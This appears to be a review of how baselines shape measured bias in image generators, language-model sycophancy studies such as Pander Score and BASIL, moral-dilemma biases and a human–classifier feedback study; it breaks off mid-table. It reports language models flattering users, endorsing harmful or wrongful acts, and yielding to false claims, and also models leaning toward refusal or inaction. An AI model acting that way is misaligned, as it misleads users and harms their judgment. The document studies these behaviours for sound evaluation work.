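Researchers who take their baseline from labour statistics rather than a selection of captions still have to choose which official category matches each prompt. When Gupta and Brown asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a cleaner", it drew women 20% of the time. In the United States, women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. The model's share of women is therefore 9 points below the figure for janitors, 69 below the figure for maids and 26 below the combined figure of 46% that Gupta and Brown used. The prompt's wording also matters, since Bianchi and colleagues got only feminine faces when they asked for "a person cleaning".

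"Scientist" has the same problem. The official category is 48% female, but it includes physicists (about 20%) and psychologists (about 75%). The highest share of women in any of the four models' images of scientists was 18%, 30 points below the whole category but only about 2 points below physicists. If the models draw people in laboratories when prompted for a scientist, a category that includes psychologists is a poor baseline.

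The amount of amplification measured also depends on whether the baseline is a national or global workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared images from commercial generators with American and global workforce figures collected by language models. Each generator produced one image for each of 75 jobs. In stereotypically male jobs, 93% of the people shown were men, 12 percentage points more than in the American workforce and 8 more than in the global one. In stereotypically female jobs, 22.5% were men, compared with 17% in the American data and 20% in the global data. Contreras, whose company makes the testing software, describes this as too few men, but the average is slightly higher than in either workforce, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for amplification therefore comes only from the stereotypically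 male jobs.

Contreras also scored each model by dividing its distance from 50% men by the workforce's distance, subtracting 1, and averaging the results for male and female jobs. Runway's Gen-4 had the highest score, +44% relative to American data, because it drew 96% men in male jobs and 4% in female ones. But it drew men in 47% of all its images, so an audit of only the total would have found it nearly balanced. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.6% against American data and −2.0% against global data. The change of sign means little with 25 images in each group, and both scores average opposite effects. Relative to the American workforce, this model increased the skew by 22% in male jobs and reduced it by 21% in female ones.

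*The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish occupational statistics to compare two generators. The table gives the share of images that showed women.

| Occupations, by women's share in Finland | Ideogram | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram is accurate in every group when the baseline is the Finnish workforce, while DALL-E 3 shows far too few women in most groups. If the baseline is instead equal shares of women and men, DALL-E 3 looks almost ideal in the first row and Ideogram looks extremely biased.

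Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested DALL-E 3 and four other generators in Germany, and found that DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally often. The studies may disagree because DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites the user's prompt before drawing, so the wording that reaches the image model may differ between them. Klassert and colleagues found no increase in bias relative to German employment figures. In technical jobs, all but one of the models drew a smaller share of men than the workforce contains. But the German figures cover broad sectors, which the researchers could match only roughly to the 151 occupations in their prompts.

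Women made up 14% of the construction and maintenance workers in images generated from English prompts and 30% in those generated from German prompts. The two sets of prompts are hard to compare, however, because German job titles have a grammatical gender. Some of the German prompts used the feminine form, which specifies a woman, and others used the masculine form, which can mean either a man or a person of unspecified gender. With the masculine form, two of the generators drew more than 80% men. This is another mismatch between the wording of a prompt and the baseline, and labour statistics can't correct it.

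A simpler test is to check only whether the gender the model draws matches the majority in each job. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew women for eleven occupations when the prompt named only the job. Seven of these have a female majority in the American workforce, one has a male majority, and three have no published figure. The test shows that the model follows the direction of the real skew, but not whether it amplifies the skew, because the result would be the same if women were 55% of the workers and 100% of the images.

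Most of the models tested in the 2026 studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current image generators. Recent studies rely on labour statistics partly because few companies publish their training images. Comparing a model's output with its training images, as Seshadri and colleagues did, requires an open collection such as LAION.

### The same model with different settings

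Even with a fixed model, prompt and baseline, the result can depend on how the user runs the model. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Roos and colleagues changed the settings of this process without retraining the model.

One setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

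guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A higher w moves the image towards a typical example of whatever the prompt names. If most of those examples in the training data share another trait, the image is more likely to have it too.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own colour in a known share of the training images, such as 90%, so they could measure amplification exactly. The digits had their usual colour less often than in the training data when guidance was low, and more often when it was high. Users can therefore make the same trained model reduce or amplify the bias by changing this one number.

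The number of steps also affected the share of men. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. That is a difference of less than 4 points, but the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The image quality score stopped improving early on, while the share of men kept rising.

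This makes it unclear which output represents what the model has learned. The researchers suggest using very many steps, because this follows the equations behind the process most closely. A study of what users see would instead need the users' settings, often the defaults.

Roos and colleagues report only how the share of men among the lawyers changed and do not call it amplification. To find the right baseline in LAION, they would have had to match captions to the prompt, as Seshadri and colleagues did. If men were 97% of the lawyers in the matched training images, the lowest share in the experiment would count as a reduction in bias and the highest as an amplification.

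## Language models that agree with the user

A researcher who claims that a language model agrees with its users too much needs a baseline for how much agreement would be right. Studies of sycophancy have used four: the model's answer when the user gives no opinion, its answer when somebody else holds the same opinion, the change that Bayes' rule would warrant, and human replies to the same message.

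Suppose a model gives a statement a 60% chance of being true. The user says the statement is false, and the model lowers its estimate to 25%. The probability it assigns to the user's view has risen from 40% to 75%. The third row of the table comes from a calculation explained below, and the second and fourth rows are invented.

| Baseline | Support for the user's view | Excess in the model's 75% | Amplification |
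|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion in the prompt | 40% | 35 points | +88% |
| Same opinion from a third party | 65% | 10 points | +15% |
| Bayes' rule, user right 70% of the time | 61% | 14 points | +23% |
| People who get the same message | 50% | 25 points | +50% |

### The model's own answer

The simplest test asks a question with and without the user's opinion and counts any change as sycophancy. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, used a range of opinions instead of one. They took 349 factual claims, for instance that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed, and had two language models write 32 prompts about each, from sceptical to convinced. The same two models then estimated how strongly the user seemed to believe the claim and how strongly the reply supported it. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

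log-odds of the reply's support = a + b · log-odds of the user's belief

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The constant a reflects the plausibility the model assigns to the claim, and b reflects how much the reply depends on the user's apparent belief. The Pander Score is 100 times the average b. If a user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, a model with a score of 28 might go from 40% to 60% support, while a model with a score of 0 would not change its answer.

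The researchers tested 18 models on questions and on instructions, in which the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true. These are some of the results from August 2026.

| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

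All 18 models scored higher for sycophancy on instructions than on questions, and a test made up only of questions would have found almost no sycophancy in Claude Fable 5. Accepting a user's premise is often harmless, for example when someone wants talking points for a debate. So the researchers kept only instructions where the truth clearly mattered, such as a doctor's request for a report that justifies sending a patient home.

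The main objection to this baseline is that a user's opinion can be evidence. Botas and colleagues chose claims about which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and dropped prompts that seemed to contain new evidence. Zero is a sensible target for such claims, but would be a poor one for a user's account of their own symptoms. The researchers also warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

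The order of the models is more reliable than the size of their scores. On questions, every tested model scored between 8 and 22 points higher with prompts written by one of the two prompt-writing models than with prompts written by the other. A score near zero may therefore be the average of a positive score on one set of prompts and a negative score on the other.

### The same opinion from somebody else

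If a model changes its answer because anybody has expressed a view, the change is not specific to the user. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, controlled for this with a third party. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. Each prompt contained a piece of evidence and came in three versions. One gave no opinion, one said that a person with a common first name believed in a certain outcome, and one said "I believe" instead. The first of BASIL's two measures is the shift in log-odds between two versions:

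shift = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the model's answer under the baseline and p₁ its answer when the user gives an opinion.

| Model | Shift from no opinion | Shift from third party |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.069 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.351 |

All these shifts are statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion alone produced a shift of 0.323. If the logarithms are natural, that shift would move an answer from 50% to 58%, and the user's opinion would move it to 60%. About four fifths of the shift counted as sycophancy under the no-opinion baseline therefore also occurred when the opinion was a third party's. GPT-4o-mini looks more sycophantic than Phi-4 with the no-opinion baseline, but with the third-party baseline, Phi-4's shift is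 2.7 times as large as GPT-4o-mini's.

The choice between these baselines can determine whether a remedy appears to work. Atwell and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the answers it gave that were most consistent with Bayes' rule. They measured the shifts in two ways, by asking for a probability once and by asking five times.

| Baseline and method | Before training | After training | Change |
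|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, asked once | 1.161 | 0.776 | −33% |
| No opinion, asked five times | 0.505 | 0.774 | +53% |
| Third party, asked once | 1.163 | 0.120 | −90% |
| Third party, asked five times | 0.350 | 0.217 | −38% |

The training made the model treat users and third parties more alike, partly by giving third parties much more influence. That reduces sycophancy as measured against the third-party baseline, but the model's answers may still move further towards a user's stated opinion than they did before the training.

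A third party's opinion can also be a different kind of evidence from the user's. A user who asks how a conversation will end may have taken part in it, while a third party identified only by a first name has no obvious connection to it. It could then be reasonable for a model to give the user's opinion some extra weight, and the comparison would overstate sycophancy. The comparison could also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues expected the third-party version to cause some sycophancy too, because a user who quotes only one opinion may seem to share it. Researchers can reduce the first problem by describing the user and the third party as equally well informed, but the second remains whenever the user reports the opinion.

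### What Bayes' rule would warrant

Neither baseline so far tells us how far a model should move. Bayes' rule does, if we know how reliable the user is. In the opening example, the model gives the statement a 0.60 chance of being true, and the user, who is right 70% of the time, denies it. Such a user would deny a true statement 30% of the time and a false one 70% of the time. The warranted figure is

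(0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.39

The model fell to 0.25. Of the total drop of 0.35, 0.21 was warranted and 0.14 was excess.

The calculation assumes that the user is equally reliable about true and false statements, and that the user's errors are independent of the model's. If both rely on the same mistaken website, the denial provides less evidence than the formula implies.

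The more serious objection is that nobody usually knows how reliable a user is, and the result depends heavily on it.

| User is right | Warranted figure | Warranted drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

The same reply is very sycophantic if the user is guessing but defers too little if the user is an expert. One solution is to state the user's reliability in the prompt. Another is to report how reliable the user would have to be to justify the reply (82% here). Readers can then decide whether that is plausible for, say, a layperson disputing a drug interaction.

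BASIL's second measure also uses Bayes' rule, but in a way that avoids the question of reliability. Atwell and colleagues asked each model how likely an outcome X was, and how likely the evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. They then calculated the warranted answer:

P*(X given E) = P(E given X) · P(X) / [P(E given X) · P(X) + P(E given not X) · (1 − P(X))]

This formula doesn't include the user's opinion, so the measure in effect gives that opinion no weight. Unlike the worked example, it therefore can't divide a shift into warranted and excess parts. It measures whether an opinion moves the model's answer towards or away from what the model's own estimates imply.

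Suppose those estimates imply 0.67. If the model answers 0.70 without an opinion and 0.80 after the user endorses X, its error grows from 0.03 to 0.13. If it answers 0.50 and then 0.60, its error shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07, although the user has shifted the answer by the same amount. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion lowered the average error by 0.012 overall. It raised the error by 0.097 when the answer was already too high and rose further, and lowered it by 0.104 when the answer was too low and rose.

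The increase in the first group follows from how the researchers defined the groups, since an answer that is too high and then rises must end up further from the target. The overall change is more informative. It was small and differed in direction between models (+0.037 for Llama 3.2 3B and −0.032 for Mistral 7B). GPT-4o-mini's answers were already off by about 0.20 when the prompt gave no opinion, so most of its inconsistency had nothing to do with sycophancy.

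The measure tests only consistency, so a model with absurd but consistent estimates would have no error. Because the measure doesn't require correct answers, it can be used for moral questions.

### Users, experts and lookup tools

The three baselines so far treat sycophancy as separate from a model's normal response to new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that the two are closely connected. In-context updating is when a model revises its answer because of something in the conversation, which is often what it should do. On this view, a model that agrees with a user's false claim has updated too much on weak evidence.

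One study gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied its source. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the user endorsed it than when a friend or an unnamed person did. But they adopted it far more often when the endorsement came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

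The researchers also tested whether models were trying to please the user. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer and might respond, and the other said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both, which is some evidence against approval-seeking. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer. However, both versions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score. That instruction may have removed a motive that is present in ordinary conversations, so the test can't rule out approval-seeking there.

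The most important result for choosing a baseline comes from comparing how often models accept the same suggestion from a user and from a trustworthy source. On half of the questions, the model had answered incorrectly and the suggestion was correct.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a trustworthy source's suggestion | User relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | −22% |
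| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | −20% |

When the baseline is answers given without a suggestion, Sonnet 5 appears almost four times as sycophantic as Opus 5. With the trustworthy source as the baseline, the two models discount the user's suggestions by about the same proportion, although Sonnet 5 distinguishes more between the two sources in percentage points (20 compared with 6). Opus 5 resists unsupported claims well, but it also ignores most good corrections.

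Attempts to reduce sycophancy caused the same problem within a single model. The researchers tried instructions that warned only about deferring to the user. On two small open models, they also tried steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. The drop in following users correlated with the drop in following reliable sources, at 0.87 for the four large models and 0.90 for the open ones.

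They then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Using only examples in which a model had given in to a user, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights that supported this behaviour and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and wordings, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these were right. A separate search using only examples with reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Repeating the original search with different examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the mechanisms for giving in to users and for following reliable sources overlap but are not identical.

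Other work partly supports this. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering against sycophancy also suppressed agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, where sycophancy was already rare (5%), steering reduced agreement with correct factual statements by 30%. With casually worded prompts, where sycophancy was common (93%), it reduced that agreement by only 3%. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which also keeps the endorsed answer fixed and changes who endorses it, argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable. Both findings are consistent with the partial overlap in weights.

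A lower rate of agreement is not enough to show that a remedy worked. Suppose a model accepts 60% of users' unsupported false claims and 90% of their well-supported corrections. One remedy lowers these figures to 20% and 30%, another to 20% and 85%. A test that measures only agreement with false claims would rate the remedies equally, although the first also makes the model reject most well-supported corrections. Shapira and colleagues recommend measuring both rates and expect that lowering the first without the second will require targeted training. Developers would also have to decide how much weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise, which the study leaves open. The study uses Bayes' rule as a standard for judging models' updates, not as a description of what models do.

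### Human replies to requests for advice

Researchers have used human replies as the baseline for messages where Bayes' rule doesn't determine the right response, such as how much sympathy to show somebody who has quarrelled with a friend. Others have done the same for cognitive biases. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o then labelled the human and model replies for behaviours that protect the user's self-image.

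| Behaviour | Models | People | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% | +50% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% | +335% |
| Offers emotional validation | 76% | 22% | +245% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% | +212% |

Accepting the user's framing was the models' most common behaviour but the one they amplified least, because people often do it too. According to the paper's abstract, models protect the user's self-image "47% more than humans". This figure seems to be the difference in percentage points between the average rates, which are 76.5% for models and 29.75% for humans. In relative terms, the models' average rate is 157% higher.

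A follow-up in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has the same ambiguity. The study tested 11 models and counted how often they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Its main finding is that the models did this 49% more often than people did.

| Messages | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
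| 2,000 forum posts whose authors were judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | no rate given | 47% |

The 87% is the human rate of 39% plus the reported gap of 48% on requests for advice, assuming the gap is in percentage points, since the study presents each model's result as a difference from the human rate. On that assumption, the models' rate is 2.2 times the human rate, an amplification of +123%. The headline 49% matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. If it is that average, it combines a difference from real human replies, a difference from zero and a plain rate without a human baseline.

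These rates also leave out replies that take no clear position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. Even the least sycophantic model still greatly exceeded the human baseline, as the news site The Decoder points out.

### Is a forum too harsh?

The posts in the second row come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. The human rate is 0% because the researchers selected only posts where users voted that the poster was in the wrong. An amplification ratio would therefore require dividing by zero, and every disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even if the model misread the post.

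A verdict also differs from one person's reply because it leaves out the more lenient readers who were outvoted. Suppose 30% of individual readers would have excused the posters. The models' rate of 51% would then be 21 points higher than the readers' rate, an amplification of 70%.

Friends may be more lenient still. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objects that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social interactions, where people flatter each other too. The human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, so they probably also reflect American norms, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in the preprint.

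In their response to Meng's letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as impartial. They report that the result also held against judgments from paid online workers, so it is less likely to have come from one harsh forum. It is still unknown whether the difference would be larger or smaller if the models were compared with friends and relatives. The evidence supports the claim that these models were less critical than impartial strangers, but not that they were more flattering than the people users would otherwise have asked.

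Another test needs no human verdict about who was right. Researchers describe the same conflict once from each party's side and count how often the model clears both narrators. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 pairs of stories and four recent models. They sent each story through the consumer app and through the API, the interface that developers use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app. The researchers could not determine which features of the apps caused these differences, but the results show that API tests are a poor substitute for testing the app that most people use.

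Random variation explains little of these rates, since repeated runs in the apps gave the same result for 91.4% of pairs. General leniency could explain more, because a model that excuses 70% of people, whoever tells the story, will excuse both narrators in about 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). Describing the conflict in the third person would help separate leniency from siding with the narrator. Wang audited an earlier version of the test in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found less of this behaviour in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

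### How agreement affects people

The *Science* study also tested how sycophantic replies affect the people who read them, in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers set up to be sycophantic or not.

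| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

A warmer tone did not significantly change these effects, nor did telling participants that a person had written the reply. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

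The baseline in these experiments is a reply that disapproves of the user, so the percentages combine the effects of approval and criticism. In the live chat, participants rated how right they were from 1 to 7, averaging about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after criticism. If people who received no reply would have averaged 4.7, approval and criticism would each account for half of the gap. The experiments had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that received no reply would have avoided that problem.

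Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. If users' ratings were the baseline, the critical model would be the one to correct.

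## Human biases repeated by language models and classifiers

People can also be the baseline when the claim is that an AI system amplifies a human bias, such as preferring to do nothing when every option is bad. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares language models' answers to moral questions with people's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compares people with a classifier trained on their answers, then tests how the classifier affects other people who work with it.

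### The preference for doing nothing

Cheung and colleagues first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

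In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for inaction over action) than people. This bias is easy to confuse with following moral rules. *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates this with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five people. Someone who refuses to push him may object to killing or may prefer to do nothing. In a reversed version, the man is already falling into the trolley's path, and grabbing his arm would save him but let the five die. A rule-follower would grab his arm, while someone with an omission bias still would not act. Cheung's models were biased toward inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

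In the other nine problems, the models were more altruistic than people. But figures from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that this depended on which option required action.

| | Altruism requires action | Altruism requires inaction |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 50% |
| Models | about 50% | 99.25% |

If both versions were equally common, the models would choose altruism about 75% of the time, an amplification of 50% relative to people. All of the excess comes from the problems where the altruistic choice was to change nothing. People showed almost no omission bias in these problems, so the models introduced a bias rather than amplifying a human one.

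*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 15 models and found that most of them differed from lay people and strongly favoured impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's well-being. Researchers can attribute such a result to altruism only if they vary which option requires action.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" changed places. A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In both, most models leaned towards "no", so the wording could reverse their advice.

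Suppose someone is in a meeting when their roommate needs help. A model answers yes 40% of the time when asked "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and 30% of the time when asked "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", so it chooses to help 70% of the time under the second wording. If half of people would help under either wording, the model's amplification of helping is −20% with the first question and +40% with the second. Averaging the two wordings gives 55%, or +10%. Someone who asked only the first question would mistake some of the model's preference for answering "no" for a preference for inaction.

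404 Media reports an average gap between the two wordings of 4.6 percentage points for people, and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the models. The difference of 5 to 29 points is a better description than the ratio of two to seven, because the ratio would suggest that the models amplified a human bias, and Cheung and colleagues found no tendency towards "no" in people.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar preference using each model's own answers as the baseline, rather than people's. It compared each model's answers to yes/no questions with its answers to the same questions when the options were the neutral labels A and B. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

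### Before and after fine-tuning

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Another had then been fine-tuned, or trained further, for use as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases.

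This is evidence that fine-tuning for chat caused the biases, and that the models did not simply copy them from human writing. Maier, one of the researchers, attributes the biases to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. However, the evidence comes from one family of models, and a pretrained model is not built to answer questions, so it could seem unbiased only because its answers hardly depended on the dilemma.

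### Newer models

The most direct follow-up, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas and collected about 1.35 million answers. Huang points out that a yes/no answer combines a verdict on the proposal, a particular word, and that word's position in the list of options. Changing the order of the options separates the effect of position from the effect of the word. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B then shows whether a model prefers to affirm whatever the question proposes.

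Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest gap. It chose a given course of action 91 percentage points less often when the answer for choosing it was "yes" than when it was "no". Of these, 70 came from a preference for the word "no" and 21 from a preference for the option printed last. Printing "no" first would therefore have reduced the gap to 49 points. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for affirming or rejecting the proposal.

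GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. But with neutral labels, it strongly preferred affirming the proposal (0.42 out of a maximum of 1). An aversion to the word "yes" may cancel out this preference in a yes/no question. The usual test would then rate the model as almost unbiased.

Reasoning helped in some cases, reducing Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points and Luna's preference for affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind at its maximum reasoning setting. But every model had at least one measurable bias in some setting, and they did not all lean towards "no".

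These results show that newer models are still sensitive to wording, but not that they are more sensitive than people, because Huang did not test people on the same reworded questions. The analysis also covers only the form of the answer, so it does not show whether newer models still prefer inaction.

Huang also let most of the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Classifiers from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. If people also gave free-text answers, they could be compared with the models in a way that does not depend on how either group reacts to "yes" and "no".

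### Which people, and how many models?

The US sample is a reasonable baseline for measuring how a model's advice differs from what Americans think, but other populations may lack omission bias. *Small-scale utilitarianism* studied a Mayangna and Miskito population in Nicaragua and found a probable aversion to using one person as a means to save others, but no omission bias. A model that amplifies an American preference for inaction would count as introducing that preference, rather than amplifying it, if this population were the baseline.

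Giving people and models identical questions does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the wording originally used with people to make the comparison fair, but acknowledged that the order and labels of the options could influence the models. This influence can be large. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about their moral judgments did not hold up.

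Comparing one model's repeated answers with single answers from many people also creates a statistical problem. If 60% of people choose inaction, this is usually because people disagree with one another, not because each person would choose inaction 60% of the time. A model that shares the majority view and always states it will choose inaction 100% of the time, so its amplification is +67% even though it agrees with most people. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found something similar in older models' choices for self-driving cars. The models' preferences were broadly similar to people's but more uncompromising.

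One solution is to give people many dilemmas each and calculate every person's omission bias separately. Researchers can then report what share of people have a bias at least as strong as the model's. If the share is 10%, the model is unusual but within the human range. A share of zero would make the claim of amplification much stronger.

Asking a model the same question thousands of times gives a precise estimate for that question but does not show how the model would answer others. Huang therefore based the uncertainty estimates on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, not on the number of answers. Wording had the most influence when a model was close to undecided, so a test of easy questions would make almost any model look consistent.

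*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) cautions against replacing human participants with models at all. Similarity to people also doesn't make a model's answers good. Answering "no" to both questions about the roommate is inconsistent, regardless of how people answer. Omission bias is harder to judge, since some moral views treat causing harm as worse than allowing it.

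### From 53% to 65%

Glickman and Sharot used a task with a correct answer, so they could measure bias in people and in the classifier against the same standard. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were more sad. It chose "more sad" 65.33% of the time, an amplification of 23% relative to the human share of 53.08%. But measured as the distance from the correct 50%, the bias grew about fivefold, from 3.08 to 15.33 percentage points.

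As with the photographs of cooks, the increase occurs because the classifier has to pick one label even in unclear cases. If p is the chance that a person would call a group sad, the classifier maximises its expected agreement with people by answering "sad" whenever p is above 50%. The human share of sad answers is the average of p, while the classifier's share is the proportion of groups with p above 50%. This invented example shows how much the two shares can differ.

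| Groups of faces | Chance that a person says sad | Sad answers from people | Sad answers from classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 that look sad | 80% | 28 | 35 |
| 30 ambiguous | 53% | 15.9 | 30 |
| 35 that look happy | 26% | 9.1 | 0 |
| All 100 | 53% | 53 | 65 |

The ambiguous groups account for most of the change. Nothing distinguishes them from one another, so the classifier always gives the answer that a slight majority of people gave. If it instead answered "sad" with probability p, it would reproduce the human rate of 53%, but it would agree with a person's answer about 60% of the time rather than 70%.

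Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by retraining the classifier on other labels. When the labels were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random except for the same bias, the classifier classified every group as sad. A small bias can therefore grow more when the human answers are noisier.

### People who worked with the classifier

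The researchers then tested a new group of 50 people. On each trial, participants answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers counted only the initial answer on each trial, so any increase in bias comes from what people learned on earlier trials. In a control condition, people replaced the classifier. They saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, and another 50 participants saw those judgments.

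| Share of "more sad" answers | With the classifier | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group of participants | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Classifier or people who saw the first group's answers | 65.33% | 54.8% |
| New participants, before seeing any answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same participants, while seeing answers | 56.3% | 51.45% |

The share rose to 61.44% in the last block of trials with the classifier, while the change from 50.6% to 51.45% with people was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the classifier spread more bias than people did. However, the human answers were much less biased to begin with, so the comparison does not show that people would resist an equally biased person.

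Two further conditions tested whether it mattered who participants thought had given the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Increase in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
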